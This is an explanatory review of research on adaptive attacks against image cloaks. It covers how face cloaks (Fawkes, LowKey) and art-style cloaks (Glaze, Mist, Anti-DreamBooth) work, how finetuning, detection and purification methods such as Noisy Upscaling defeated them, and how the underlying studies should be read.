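# Adaptive attacks on image cloaks for faces and art styles

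## What image cloaks are and how they are meant to work

An image cloak is a small, computed change that a user makes to a picture before posting it, to mislead AI models that later train on the posted version. The word also refers to the software that computes the change. Some cloaks are meant to keep facial recognition systems from identifying people, and others to keep image generators from copying artists' styles. In both cases, the user publishes the altered picture and keeps the original private. The two should look nearly the same to other people.

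The people these tools are meant to stop can read about them too. An adaptive attack is an attempt to defeat a cloak by someone who knows about it and chooses a method to suit. Two research teams have tried this on the best-known tools. In *Data Poisoning Won't Save You From Facial Recognition*, Radiya-Dixit, Hong and colleagues (2021) defeated the face cloaks Fawkes and LowKey. In *Adversarial Perturbations Cannot Reliably Protect Artists From Generative AI*, Hönig, Rando and colleagues (2024) defeated the art cloaks Glaze, Mist and Anti-DreamBooth.

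### What the cloaks are for

The trainer of a face search engine, meaning whoever builds it, collects photos and the names attached to them from social media and the open web, then matches new photos, say from a security camera, against that collection. The best-known trainer is Clearview AI, which by 2020 had gathered more than three billion photos without asking the people in them, according to *Fawkes* (Shan, Wenger and colleagues, 2020). In October 2026 the company was still fighting regulators over the collection, contesting a British fine and arguing that an order to delete data could end its business (Burt, 2026, *Clearview AI spars with UK ICO over facial recognition as monitoring*). A month earlier, Kimery described a Clearview prototype that could go from a face match to automated research into the person's background and associates (2026, *Clearview AI prototype points to next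 phase of facial recognition*).

The threat to artists is style mimicry. A forger downloads an artist's work (20 pieces can be enough) and uses it to finetune, or further train, a freely available model such as Stable Diffusion. The forger can then generate any subject in that artist's style. *Glaze* (Shan, Cryan and colleagues, 2023) reports that this takes less than 20 minutes on a cheap graphics card. A Reddit user had already copied the American artist Hollie Mengert's style this way and released the model for anyone to use. Artists can avoid mimicry by not posting their work, but most find their customers by posting it.

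### Perturbations, budgets and transfer

All five tools add adversarial perturbations, which are changes to a model's input that look small but have a large effect on the model. Random noise of the same size would have much less effect. To find an effective pattern, the software calculates how a slight change in each pixel would affect the model's output, adjusts every pixel slightly to move the output toward the intended result, and repeats. Fawkes takes 1,000 such steps and Mist takes 100.

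A perturbation budget limits how much a cloak can change a picture. Mist limits the change to each pixel, so no colour value may move by more than 17 on the usual scale from 0 to 255. Fawkes and Glaze instead limit a score for how different two pictures look to people. Fawkes uses DSSIM, and Glaze uses LPIPS, which compares the pictures through a neural network's features. A larger budget allows a stronger cloak but makes the picture look worse.

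Cloaking software needs a model to calculate the perturbation, but the user does not have the trainer's model. The software therefore uses a surrogate model, a known model that does a similar job, in the hope that the cloak will also mislead the trainer's model. If it does, the cloak is said to transfer. There is some reason to expect transfer, because networks that learn similar tasks tend to share weaknesses, but it is not guaranteed for any particular pair of models.

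Researchers have made disguises, such as glasses printed with adversarial patterns and stickers for hats, that a person wears so that a camera's photo fools the system. A cloak instead alters the posted pictures that the trainer uses to build the system, with the aim of making it fail on ordinary, clean photos of the user. Someone with a disguise acts after the system exists and can try another disguise later, but a cloak user has to act before the system is trained and cannot alter a photo that the trainer has already downloaded.

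### Face cloaks: Fawkes and LowKey

A typical facial recognition system runs each photo through a feature extractor, a network that turns a picture into a list of numbers (an embedding) so that pictures of the same person lie close together. Photos with known names form the gallery. When a new photo comes in, the system computes its embedding, finds the gallery photo with the nearest embedding, and returns that photo's name. Large systems of this kind can add a new person without retraining, using a posted photo as a reference. A cloak is meant to make the posted photo unreliable as a reference.

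Real embeddings have hundreds of numbers, but this invented example uses two. Suppose Ann's clean photos land near (0,0) and Bob's near (2,0). Ann cloaks everything she posts, and her cloaked photos land near (5,5). A street camera then takes a clean photo of her, with the embedding (0.3,0). That is 1.7 from Bob's photos and the square root of 4.7² + 5², or about 6.9, from Ann's cloaked photos. Bob's photos are nearer, so the system identifies her as Bob. If she had posted the originals, the nearest photos would have been her own, 0.3 away.

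Small changes to the example make the cloak fail. If Bob and everyone else are removed from the gallery, the system names Ann again, because her cloaked photos are then the nearest. Shan and colleagues saw this effect with Fawkes, where protection was 68% when the model had only two people to tell apart and above 99% with more than six. A friend who posts one clean photo under Ann's name also undoes the cloak, because that photo puts a reference back near (0,0). The cloak must also transfer to the trainer's extractor. If that extractor places her cloaked photos at (1,1), they are only about 1.2 from the camera's photo, closer than Bob, and the system identifies her.

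Fawkes, released by the University of Chicago in 2020, shifts the embeddings of the user's photos towards those of another person. It picks someone from a public set of faces whose embeddings are very different from the user's and pairs each of the user's photos x with a photo y of that person. It then searches for the change δ that minimizes the distance between the embeddings of x+δ and y, within a DSSIM budget of 0.007. The other person need not be in the trainer's gallery, since they serve only as a target for the search. Using a real face as the target also avoids abnormal embeddings that a trainer could easily spot.

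The Fawkes team found that a cloak computed on one extractor might move the embedding only slightly on another. They therefore trained the surrogate further on perturbed pictures to make it less sensitive to small changes. A cloak that still moves the embedding on this surrogate tends to do so on other models as well. The team reported protection of at least 95% regardless of how the trainer built the model, and 100% against commercial services from Microsoft, Amazon and Face++. However, the commercial test used only 82 photos of one of the paper's authors, 50 to upload and 32 to test.

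LowKey followed in January 2021, from the University of Maryland and the US Naval Academy. Cherepanova, Foley and colleagues (2021), in *LowKey*, dropped the landmark and pushed each photo away from its own original embedding, in whatever direction worked. They did so on four surrogates at once. For each surrogate f, the software tries to increase

‖f(x) − f(x′)‖² + ‖f(x) − f(G(x′))‖²

where x is the original, x′ the cloaked photo and G a slight blur. It averages this over the surrogates and subtracts a penalty proportional to the LPIPS difference between x and x′. The blurred term is there so that the cloak survives a trainer who smooths the photos first.

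Cherepanova and colleagues ran a much larger test. They cloaked the gallery photos of 100 people in a collection of 530 celebrities, and added a million photos of strangers for the Amazon test. Amazon's service put the right name first for 93.7% of clean photos when the gallery was uncloaked and for 0.6% when it carried LowKey cloaks; Microsoft's figures were 90.5% and 0.1%. With Fawkes at its highest setting, Amazon still got 77.5% right and Microsoft 74.2%. This is a competitor's test of Fawkes, but it used the Fawkes team's own code, and its scale alone means it deserves more weight than the 100% result.

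Clearview's chief executive, Hoan Ton-That, objected that his company could use Fawkes to make its model better at reading altered photos. Ben Zhao, one of Fawkes's makers, replied in August 2020, in the University of Chicago's *UChicago CS Researchers Create New Protection Against Facial Recognition*, that training on cloaked photos would only corrupt the model, because it could not distinguish them from uncloaked ones. The attack by Radiya-Dixit and colleagues contradicted Zhao's claim.

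### Art cloaks: Glaze, Mist and Anti-DreamBooth

Stable Diffusion is a latent diffusion model. Its encoder compresses a picture into a smaller set of numbers, the latent representation, and its decoder turns such numbers back into a picture. In training, the software adds random noise to the latent representation, and another network, the denoiser, learns to predict that noise with the help of a caption. To make a new picture, the model starts from pure noise, removes the predicted noise step by step, guided by the text prompt, and decodes the result. A forger can finetune the model by continuing this training on an artist's pictures, with the artist's name in every caption. Including the name in a prompt is then enough to produce pictures in the artist's style.

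Finetuning usually leaves the encoder unchanged, and most forgers start from the same public model, so an art cloak can often use the forger's actual encoder as its surrogate. The designers of face cloaks could not do this. But art is harder to cloak in another respect, because a latent representation has to hold enough to rebuild the whole picture, including objects and layout, while a face embedding mostly holds what tells people apart. When Shan and colleagues tried Fawkes and LowKey on paintings, both did poorly even with plainly visible changes, because they used the perturbation budget to shift everything at once.

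Glaze, from the same Chicago laboratory as Fawkes, tries to shift the style alone. It picks a target style some way from the artist's own and has an image model redraw the artist's picture in it, with the same content. Then it searches for the cloak δ that minimises

‖E(x+δ) − t‖² + α·max(LPIPS(x+δ, x) − p, 0)

Here x is the original picture, E is the encoder, and t is the encoding of the redrawn picture. The first term is the squared distance between the encoding of the cloaked picture and t. The original and the redrawn version show the same scene and differ mostly in style, so reducing this distance mainly shifts the encoded style. The second term penalizes cloaks whose LPIPS score exceeds the budget p. With p at 0.05, a score of 0.04 adds no penalty, and a score of 0.08 adds 0.03 times α, the weight that sets how severe the penalty is. If the cloak works, a model that trains on a cloaked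 charcoal portrait learns to associate the artist's name with a style like Van Gogh's.

The team asked artists to judge the results, with 1,156 taking part in the main survey. With p at 0.05, more than 92% were willing to post the cloaked pictures, and about 93% of their ratings were that the protection had succeeded, compared with under 5% for uncloaked pictures. The success rate stayed above 85% after several countermeasures, including purification, which means processing a cloaked picture to remove the cloak before using it. The team tried adding noise and JPEG compression, then cleaning up the generated images. But protection counted as successful whenever artists found the mimicry poor, so Glaze could get credit for flaws caused by a forger's clumsy processing.

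Liang and Wu (2023), in *Mist*, also targeted the encoder but did not use the redrawn picture. One mode of Mist, which Hönig and colleagues later tested, pulls the encoding of every artwork towards the same unrelated image. By default this is a dense pattern of the word "MIST", whose high contrast and repetition seemed to help. A second mode raises the denoiser's prediction error, and the default cloak combines the two. Liang and Wu presented Mist as the only tool in their comparison that still worked after a forger cropped and resized the pictures, but their own figures show that cropping alone removed most of the protection. On a score for how closely generated images resemble the source paintings, the default cloak lowered the result for finetuned models from 0.88 to 0.10, and cropping raised it back to 0.72.

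*Anti-DreamBooth* (Van Le, Phung and colleagues, 2023) was developed to protect photographs of people from DreamBooth, a finetuning method that lets anyone generate new images of a person from a few photos. Its cloak targets the denoiser, which the forger's finetuning changes. A cloak computed on the original denoiser may therefore not work on the finetuned one, so the method simulates the finetuning while computing the cloak. In each round, the software copies the surrogate model, finetunes the copy on clean photos of the person, and adjusts the cloaks to raise the copy's error. It then finetunes the surrogate itself on the newly cloaked photos, as a forger would, and starts the next round.

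In Van Le and colleagues' main test, a face detector found no face in 63% of the images generated by models trained on cloaked photos, compared with 7% without cloaks. Saving the cloaked photos as medium-quality JPEGs cut the 63% to 11%, and the generated faces again resembled the right person nearly as well as without a cloak. The researchers still called the cloak reasonably robust to ordinary processing because image quality continued to suffer.

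Fawkes had nearly 100,000 downloads by 3 August 2020, more than 500,000 by April 2021 and more than 840,000 by May 2022, the last count its makers gave, according to BGR's *This Free App Protects Your Photos From Facial Recognition* (2026). Glaze came out in March 2023 and passed 740,000 downloads by June. Zhao put its downloads at five million after 21 months, and the count has since risen to almost seven million, according to the University of Chicago Magazine's *Poisoning the machine*. The Glaze team told artists from the start that the tool was not a permanent solution and that a later method might expose pictures they had already posted.

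## Faces: the tests of Fawkes and LowKey

Fawkes's makers expected facial recognition companies to look for ways round it. Zhao told the University of Chicago in 2020 that there might be short-term countermeasures, but that image-modification tools would still help protect people in the long run. Radiya-Dixit and colleagues argue that the trainer has the advantage in the long run, because the user has to choose a cloak first and the trainer can wait years before responding.

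### The game in rounds

Earlier papers tested cloaks in a single round, in which the user cloaks some photos and the trainer builds a model from them. The user wins if the cloaked photos still look like the originals and the model misidentifies clean photos of the user. Radiya-Dixit and colleagues extended this to many rounds. In each round, the user posts new photos and the trainer adds them to those from earlier rounds. Both sides can change their methods between rounds, but the user cannot change a photo that the trainer already has.

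Suppose a user posts cloaked photos in 2021, and in 2023 the trainer finds a method that resists that cloak. The trainer can apply it to the 2021 photos and recognise the user from then on, ignoring any newer photos with a better cloak. The old photos stay useful because faces change slowly, and a model trained on photos of someone at 20 can still recognise them at 30. A cloak therefore has to withstand every method invented in the years that follow. Radiya-Dixit and colleagues say there can be no arms race, because a better cloak can't protect photos that are already posted.

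The trainer also knows more than the user. Anyone could download Fawkes or send photos to LowKey's website, so a trainer could make any number of cloaked photos to study. The user usually has no access to the trainer's model and may never find out whether the cloak worked.

Unlike someone who cloaks a photo, someone who wears a disguise in front of the camera acts after the recognition model is in place. One such disguise is a pattern painted on the face. *Adversarial Camouflage* (2026) reports that these patterns work well against convolutional networks but less consistently against vision transformers, a newer type of network. A wearer who learned of this could try another pattern. But the wearer loses this advantage if the operator keeps the footage, because a later model can search it again and the wearer can no longer change the disguise.

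### A trainer who knows about the cloak

Radiya-Dixit and colleagues ran their tests on FaceScrub, which has more than 50,000 photos of 530 celebrities. They treated 70% of each person's photos as scraped from the web and kept the other 30% for testing. In each run, one person cloaked all of their scraped photos at the tool's strongest setting, and the other 529 people used no cloak. The system then gave each test photo the name on the nearest scraped photo. The error rate is the share of the cloak user's test photos that got the wrong name, so a high error rate means the cloak worked. The researchers averaged it over 20 runs, with a different user each time. They repeated the main tests on PubFig, which has about 11,000 photos of 150 celebrities, and got similar results.

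For the adaptive trainer, the researchers started with an existing feature extractor called WebFace and photos of 265 people, half of those in FaceScrub. They ran the photos through the cloaking tools so that they had clean and cloaked versions of each. Then they added a layer that names the person in a photo, finetuned the whole network to name both versions correctly, and removed the layer. This training pushes the extractor to produce similar features for the two versions. None of the 265 people served as the cloak user in the tests, so the extractor was tested on cloaked faces it had not trained on.

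Before this finetuning, the error rate for cloak users was between 55% and 77%, depending on the tool, compared with 8% for people without cloaks. Afterwards, it was no higher than the average user's. In the earlier example, the original extractor placed Ann's cloaked photos near (5,5), far from the street camera's photo of her at (0.3,0). After training on other people's photos, the extractor might place them near (0.4,0.2), about 0.2 from the camera's photo, and the system would name her correctly.

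The adaptive trainer also avoids the corruption that Zhao had predicted, because they make the cloaked photos themselves and know which clean photo each one came from. A trainer might get some of the benefit of adaptive training by accident, because many users will have both cloaked and clean photos online under the same name, and training on these also teaches a model to ignore the cloak.

The task is easier than ordinary adversarial training because Ann's cloak doesn't change after she posts it. In ordinary adversarial training, a model is trained to resist perturbations computed against itself, so the perturbations change whenever the model does.

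The method relies on different people's cloaks being alike. Radiya-Dixit and colleagues suggest a tool could use secret randomness for each user, so learning to ignore other people's cloaks would not help with Ann's. Neither Fawkes nor LowKey achieved this, and they left it as an open problem. Secret randomness would also not stop a trainer who waits for a better extractor.

They also trained a detector to tell cloaked photos from clean ones, using photos of 25 people, and tested it on 20 others. On both LowKey and the strongest Fawkes setting, it found 99.8% of the cloaked photos, and 99.8% of the photos it flagged were cloaked. A trainer could use it to throw out cloaked photos and keep any clean ones. A detector trained on Fawkes also found 99.8% of LowKey photos, but one trained on LowKey found only 43.9% of Fawkes photos. The second detector still gave a random cloaked photo a higher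 score than a random clean one about 98% of the time, so a lower threshold for flagging photos would probably have caught many more.

Radiya-Dixit and colleagues warn that the police might single out people whose photos show signs of cloaking. They tested the detector on equal numbers of cloaked and clean photos, but cloaked photos are probably rare online. If one photo in a thousand were cloaked, about two in three flagged photos would be clean at the same error rates. These false positives would matter little to a trainer who only discards flagged photos, but they would make the detector a poor basis for suspecting anyone.

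### A trainer who waits

The oblivious trainer knows nothing about cloaks and just applies a newer extractor to old photos. Radiya-Dixit and colleagues tested this with seven extractors. Six were standard face recognition models, and the seventh was CLIP, a general OpenAI model trained to match pictures with text, which they finetuned on faces.

| Cloak | Released | Extractors it fooled | Extractors it did not fool |
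|---|---|---|---|
| Fawkes 0.3 | July 2020 | WebFace, its surrogate | The other six |
| LowKey | January 2021 | All six face models, including MagFace | Finetuned CLIP |
| Fawkes 1.0 | April 2021 | Celeb1M, its surrogate, and older face models | MagFace and finetuned CLIP |

Updating Fawkes did not protect people who had already used the old version. When a user cloaked all their photos with version 1.0, the error rate on Celeb1M was 100%. When they cloaked half with version 0.3 and half with version 1.0, it fell to 6%, because the version 0.3 cloaks had no effect on Celeb1M and those photos worked as clean references.

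The paper presents these results as evidence that cloaks fail as face recognition improves, but the release dates support this less well than the paper suggests. Fawkes 0.3 failed on several models that were already available when it came out. Fawkes 1.0 came out after both CLIP (January 2021) and MagFace (March 2021), so neither counts as a future model for it. LowKey worked on all the standard models of its time and on MagFace, the one newer face model it was tested on. The results do show that a trainer with several extractors is likely to have one that resists a given cloak. That may be enough to defeat cloaks in practice, since the user does not know which extractor the trainer will use.

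Radiya-Dixit and colleagues measured the effect of time more directly in a separate experiment. They took four leading image classifiers from 2015 and computed perturbations that fooled all of them, much as LowKey does with its surrogates. They then tested later models on the altered pictures. ResNet-101, from December 2015, classified 8% of them correctly, compared with 76% of the unaltered ones. A vision transformer from October 2020 classified 57% correctly, compared with 83% of the unaltered ones.

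Progress between those two models was uneven. One model from May 2018 scored 49% on the altered pictures, while the models tested from the following two years scored between 26% and 44%. Even the 2020 transformer lost 26 percentage points. The perturbations did weaken over time, but the paper's description of them as "near-ineffective" on later models is too strong when only the first guess counts. It fits better when a model gets five guesses, since the transformer's five included the right answer for 86% of the altered pictures.

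The CLIP result also needs a closer look, since it is the only one in which an oblivious trainer beat LowKey. The original CLIP model identified 83% of clean FaceScrub photos, and its error rate under LowKey was 29%. Finetuning on faces raised its accuracy above 95% but removed most of its resistance to cloaks. To get some of that back, Radiya-Dixit and colleagues averaged the weights of the two models:

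θ = α·θ_tuned + (1 − α)·θ_CLIP

Setting α to 0 gives the original model, and setting it to 1 gives the finetuned one. They chose 0.6, which gave 92% accuracy on clean photos and a 16% error rate under LowKey. That is about twice the error rate for people without cloaks, but LowKey users still have little protection because the system recognises them 84% of the time.

The case against LowKey is much stronger for an adaptive trainer than for an oblivious one, who might not have arrived at this model. The researchers report that 0.6 gave both good accuracy and good resistance to cloaks, but a trainer who had never heard of cloaks could not have measured that resistance. If such a trainer cared only about accuracy on clean photos, they would have kept the fully finetuned model, which LowKey could still fool much of the time. They might have averaged the weights for some other reason, since the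 technique comes from research on keeping models reliable when pictures differ from their training data.

### Accuracy and the photos already online

A company might hesitate to use a model that resists cloaks if it is worse at recognising everyone else. Radiya-Dixit and colleagues avoided this problem by running MagFace first and using a more resistant model only when MagFace found no close match. In the example, a clean photo of Ann was 1.7 from Bob's photos, while a real match would be about 0.3 away, so the system would run the second model. The researchers set the threshold for a close match so that fewer than 2% of clean photos went through both models. The combined system was at least as accurate as MagFace on clean photos and also resisted the cloaks.

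Users could try to defeat this by working together. Ann could cloak her photos to closely match Bob's real face, so that the system would confidently identify Bob as Ann. The trainer could respond by running the cloak detector on the matching photo and ignoring the match if it found a cloak. The users would then need a cloak that also fooled the detector, and they would have to choose it before knowing which detector the trainer would use.

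Most people also have a simpler problem, because in the tests a single uncloaked photo in the gallery undid most of the protection, even when the user had cloaked all the others. Shan and colleagues had reported that Fawkes kept more than 80% protection when clean photos leaked. The two teams used different matching methods, which probably explains part of the gap. The Fawkes team mostly trained a classifier on all of a person's photos together, so the cloaked ones could outweigh a few clean ones, whereas a system that looks for the nearest photo needs only one clean photo to identify the person.

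In *FoggySight* (2021), Evtimov, Sturmfels and Kohno proposed that many users protect each other by uploading photos altered so that a recognition system would match them to a particular person. A search for that person would then return mostly wrong names. Radiya-Dixit and colleagues reply that a trainer could use only photos posted before the first face cloaks came out. Anyone who had a named photo online before 2020 would remain exposed, however good later cloaks became. The objection is weaker for children and others who had no named photos online by then.

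Radiya-Dixit and colleagues list several limits to their tests. They used tidy collections of celebrity photos with only one cloak user at a time, which may have made the trainer's job easier. Other choices helped the cloak user. A match counted only if the system's first guess was correct, while the police might accept a list of 50 candidates. The photos were also already cropped and aligned, so the cloaks did not have to survive a trainer's own processing. That matters because, according to *Unlearnable Faces* (2026), converting photos to greyscale, compressing them as JPEGs or resizing them removes much of the protection that earlier tools provide.

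### The makers' response and later face cloaks

The Fawkes team largely accepted the argument about time. In *SoK*, a survey of tools against facial recognition, Wenger, Shan and colleagues (2021) wrote that no existing tool gave lasting protection, and that a trainer who keeps adapting may always, or at least eventually, beat cloaks like Fawkes. They pointed out that a trainer can attack a saved photo any number of times and needs to succeed only once. They still considered such cloaks promising, and suggested that social media platforms could apply them to everyone's photos and do more to prevent scraping.

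Later research found an even simpler attack. Fan, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *DivTrackee versus DynTracker*, tested a tracker that adds each photo it recognises to its gallery and then searches again. Starting from one cloaked photo, it recognised 38.7% of a person's clean photos under Fawkes and 9.4% under LowKey. By the end it recognised almost 99% under both, because each clean photo it recognises becomes a good reference for finding the rest. These figures come from a single person's photos, but the method is realistic. Wenger and colleagues note that US border authorities already add photos of foreign travellers to a larger database as references.

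Fan and colleagues also built a new cloak, DivTrackee, to resist this tracker. Unlike Fawkes, it is meant to stop a tracker from recognising the posted photos themselves. It makes small, makeup-like changes, guides each photo towards a different randomly chosen face, and avoids results that resemble its previous ones. The tracker found about 30% of the cloaked photos in three collections and about 50% in a fourth, compared with more than 80% when most earlier tools were used. However, the main tests used ready-made extractors that had not trained on DivTrackee's output, so they do not show whether the cloak would survive the finetuning that defeated Fawkes and LowKey.

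Other recent work gives little reason to expect lasting protection. *Personalized Face Privacy Protection From a Single Image* (2026) compares several cloaks on fixed models, including a version of OPOM that protected 68.5% of photos on its own surrogate model but only 43.3% on another. *Make Identity Unextractable yet Perceptible* (2025) found that updates to Fawkes had only a weak effect on its transfer, and concluded that cloaks of this kind were no longer reliable against commercial services, which keep changing. DIYPhotography's *This Free App Protects Your Face From Facial Recognition* (2026) still called Fawkes relevant, with some caveats. Radiya-Dixit and colleagues had worried about this kind of advice, because people who trust a cloak may post photos they would otherwise have kept private.

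They concluded that people need laws to protect them from facial recognition. Since February 2025, the EU's AI Act has banned AI systems that build or expand facial recognition databases by untargeted scraping of face pictures from the internet or CCTV, with fines of up to €35 million or 7% of a company's annual turnover, according to AlgorithmWatch. Biometric Update, citing the official guidelines, reports that the ban does not cover targeted searches for particular people or scraping that involves no AI.

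## Art styles: the tests of Glaze, Mist and Anti-DreamBooth

The finetuning that defeated Fawkes and LowKey works badly against art cloaks. Shan and colleagues tried it on Glaze, training Stable Diffusion on cloaked art until the cloaks affected it less. The generated pictures then showed less of the false style, but the training also spoiled them, and more than 88% of artists' ratings still counted Glaze as successful. The team attributed the difference to the models' outputs. A face recognition system only has to return the right name, so a cloak that has lost most of its strength usually has no effect. An image generator's output changes a little with every change in its encodings, so even a weak cloak can leave a visible flaw. A forger therefore has to remove nearly all of the cloak without damaging the art.

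### IMPRESS and the reply to it

Cao, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *IMPRESS*, claimed to have done this by purification. They had noticed that an ordinary picture comes out of Stable Diffusion's encoder and decoder almost unchanged, while a Glazed picture comes out visibly different. Their software starts from the cloaked picture and searches for a similar one that survives the round trip. It minimizes

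‖x′ − D(E(x′))‖² + α·max(LPIPS(x′, x_c) − p, 0)

where x_c is the cloaked picture, x′ the purified one, E the encoder and D the decoder. The first term measures how much the round trip changes x′. The second keeps x′ close to the cloaked picture, which already looks much like the original, so the forger never needs the original itself.

To test this, Cao and colleagues finetuned models on 24 works by each of several painters from the WikiArt collection. They counted mimicry as successful if a classifier ranked the painter's genre in its top three out of about 40. With a classifier based on CLIP, the success rate was 90.8% for uncloaked art, 42.5% for Glazed art and 87.0% for Glazed art after IMPRESS. They also adapted the cloak to IMPRESS by adding the round-trip term to Glaze's objective, but purification still brought the rate back to 81.9%. All these tests used their own reconstruction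 of Glaze from its published description.

Glaze's developers, Shan, Wu and colleagues, ran the IMPRESS code themselves for *A Response to Glaze Purification via IMPRESS* (2023). They pointed out that the original tests had focused on painters such as Monet and Van Gogh, whose styles Stable Diffusion had already learned. When they tried IMPRESS on art by two living artists, Karla Ortiz and Kim Van Deun, the mimicry was full of artifacts. IMPRESS also did poorly on smooth painting styles, even those of well-known historical painters, and it blurred art that had no cloak.

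The Glaze team also objected to the scoring. A very bad cubist painting is still recognisably cubist, so a genre classifier can count a picture as successful mimicry even if no one would want it. This is a fair criticism, though the original Glaze paper had used the same kind of score alongside artists' ratings. The team said it had dropped the measure in October 2023. Its own evidence against IMPRESS was a few example pictures with no ratings, so the exchange did not establish how human judges would rate purified art.

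### An ordinary finetuning script

Hönig and colleagues finetuned Stable Diffusion on Glazed art with an off-the-shelf script and found that the protection was weaker than the Glaze team's results suggested, even before they tried to remove the cloak. A forger using the same script could have benefited without knowing that the art was cloaked.

Glaze computes its cloak on the encoder, but what the model learns from the resulting encodings also depends on the forger's choices, such as the captions and the length of training. A poor finetuning setup, like clumsy processing, can make a cloak look more effective than it is.

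The Glaze team tested its tool against one outside service, scenario.gg, and artists judged the protection successful in more than 92% of their ratings. But the service mimicked even uncloaked art less well than the team's own method did, probably because it trained for fewer steps. Its failure on Glazed art is therefore weak evidence of how a more capable forger would do.

### Four ways to remove a cloak

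Hönig and colleagues then tested four methods against all three cloaks. In the simplest, Gaussian noising, the forger adds a random amount to each pixel before finetuning, which disrupts the cloak's carefully computed pattern. But a model trained on noisy pictures learns to make noisy pictures. When Shan and colleagues had tried noise against Glaze, the quality of the mimicry fell at least as fast as the cloak's effect.

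DiffPure adds noise and then takes it out again. Nie, Guo and colleagues (2022), in *Diffusion Models for Adversarial Purification*, developed it to protect image classifiers from adversarial perturbations, so a forger who uses it is turning a defence against the artist. The software first mixes the cloaked picture x_c with random noise ε:

x_t = √a·x_c + √(1 − a)·ε

The number a lies between 0 and 1, and a lower value means more noise. A diffusion model then removes the noise. Nie and colleagues proved that adding noise brings the distributions of clean and perturbed pictures steadily closer together.

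Suppose a single pixel's brightness is 100 in the original and 108 in the cloaked version. Without noise, the two are easy to tell apart. If the noise has a standard deviation of 10, the best possible guess about which version a noisy pixel came from is right about 66% of the time, and at a standard deviation of 30 this falls to about 55%. A whole picture gives far more evidence than one pixel, but the diffusion model was trained to restore ordinary pictures, not cloaks.

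Adding more noise removes more of the cloak but also more of the picture, so the forger has to find an intermediate level. This is harder with art than it was for Nie and colleagues, who had to keep only enough of the picture for a classifier to recognise, say, a dog. The forger also wants to keep the brushwork, which can be as fine as the cloak. If the purifying model is a latent diffusion model, it also has to encode the cloaked picture first, and its encoder may be similar to the one the cloak was designed to mislead.

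Noisy Upscaling, the most successful of the four, adds noise to a picture and then enlarges it with a model that fills in suitable fine detail. Upscaling alone leaves the cloak in place because the upscaler reproduces the cloak's pattern as part of the picture. Adding noise without upscaling weakens the cloak but doesn't remove it, and leaves the picture grainy. The combination works much better because the noise hides the cloak's fine pattern from the upscaler, which then replaces the grain with new detail based on the pictures it was trained on.

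The larger features of the art survive because random noise averages out. Noise with a standard deviation of 30 per pixel shrinks to 3 when averaged over a 10 by 10 block, so the upscaler can still detect the shapes and colours. The Glaze team compares the method to firing many small pellets at a picture and having a diffusion model fill in the holes.

In 2023, the Glaze team tested denoising and upscaling on the pictures generated by the finetuned model. By then the model had already learned from the cloaked art, and cleaning its output could not undo that. Hönig and colleagues instead cleaned the training pictures before finetuning. Their result does not contradict the earlier one, but it shows that the Glaze team had not tested the more dangerous order of steps.

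The fourth method, IMPRESS++, extends IMPRESS with further clean-up steps. It is the most complicated of the four and the only one that has to run calculations through the weights of the model under attack. Stable Diffusion's weights are public. IMPRESS++ had no clear advantage over the simpler methods.

### The user study

To compare the methods, Hönig and colleagues finetuned Stable Diffusion 2.1 on the work of five historical and five contemporary artists, using 18 pictures from each. They then generated pictures from ten prompts per artist. Five annotators judged each pair of pictures made from the same prompt, one by a model trained on cloaked art and the other by a model trained on the originals. Each annotator chose which picture had better quality and which better fitted the artist's style.

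The success rate is the share of votes that went to the picture from cloaked art. Ten prompts and five annotators give 50 votes per artist on each question, so 20 votes for the pictures from cloaked art would be a success rate of 40%. At 50%, annotators have no overall preference, and the cloak has gained the artist nothing. The mimicry may still be poor at that rate, because it is only being compared with what the forger could have made from uncloaked art.

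The cloaks protected art better against naive mimicry, where the forger trains on the cloaked art as it is, than against mimicry that used countermeasures.

| Art used for finetuning | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Cloaked, after Noisy Upscaling: historical artists | 42.2% |
| Cloaked, after Noisy Upscaling: contemporary artists | 43.5% |
| Cloaked, best of the four methods | 51–62%, depending on the cloak and the question |
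| Uncloaked, after upscaling | 50% for quality, 48.3% for style |

Noisy Upscaling did almost equally well on historical and contemporary artists, which bears on the dispute over IMPRESS. If Noisy Upscaling worked only when the model had already learned the style, it should have done worse on the contemporary artists. But with five artists in each group, the comparison could have missed a moderate difference.

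### How close the forger gets to parity

Forgeries made with Noisy Upscaling did not quite match those made from uncloaked art. Each cloak received 500 votes per question. If annotators had no preference and voted independently, the average would usually fall within about four points of 50%. A shortfall of seven or eight points is therefore unlikely to be chance, although votes on the same pair of pictures are not fully independent. A little of the cloak probably survives the upscaling, which does not seem to cause the shortfall itself because it made almost no difference to uncloaked art. What survives still protects the artist poorly, since annotators preferred the forger's picture to one made from the uncloaked originals more than four times in ten.

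The best-of-4 result represents a forger who tries all four methods and keeps the best picture. It looks stronger, at above 50% for every cloak, but Hönig and colleagues used the same annotators' votes to choose the best method and to score it. This favours whichever method got more votes by chance.

If all four methods were at parity and each picture got five independent votes, the highest of the four scores would average about 72%. If the best method was chosen using the quality and style votes together, ten for each picture, the average would be about 66%. The reported 51–62% is below both. If each method won only 35% of votes, the highest score would still average about 57% in the five-vote case, so the result is compatible with every method falling well short of parity.

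A forger can realistically make several pictures and keep the best one, whether or not the art is cloaked. A fair test would therefore have compared the best of four pictures from cloaked art with the best of four from the originals, with one group of annotators choosing the pictures and another voting.

Scores also differ widely between artists, which the averages don't show. Some of this variation is chance, because a score based on 50 votes can easily be seven points too high or too low. But newer evidence suggests that much of it is real. Kang, Park and colleagues (2026), in *How Well Is My Artwork Protected?*, applied six other cloaking methods to 300 artworks and finetuned a separate model on each artwork. Protection varied more between artworks than between repeated runs on the same artwork, and artworks that were hard to protect with one method tended to be hard to protect with the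 others.

Kang and colleagues also looked at using the same method and strength for every artwork. On one measure of style, 18% of the artworks scored below the level at which human raters had judged about half of the generated pictures to be failed mimicry. Among the hardest quarter of artworks, 48% did. Strong purification removed most of the protection, whichever method and strength the artist chose. These scores are automated, but they support the view that an artist can't infer much about their own pictures from a tool's average.

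### The judges and the newer versions

Hönig and colleagues recruited their annotators through a crowdworking platform. Six months earlier, Shan and colleagues had warned that people recruited this way often lack the expertise to judge mimicry. But the task here was easier than the one Shan and colleagues had in mind, because annotators only compared two pictures and did not have to decide whether either was a convincing imitation. The annotators also marked down naive mimicry, so they could see at least the more obvious damage. Many people who buy or commission art are not artists, so the judgement of non-artists matters to an artist's income.

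Participants who see no difference have to guess, which moves the score towards 50% and so biases this study in the forger's favour. If a third of the votes were guesses and the rest went 60 to 40 against the forger's picture, the success rate would be about 43%, close to what Noisy Upscaling achieved. Professional artists might therefore have found somewhat more protection left. They might also have cared more about small flaws, as the high ratings in the original Glaze study suggest, but that study did not include Noisy Upscaling.

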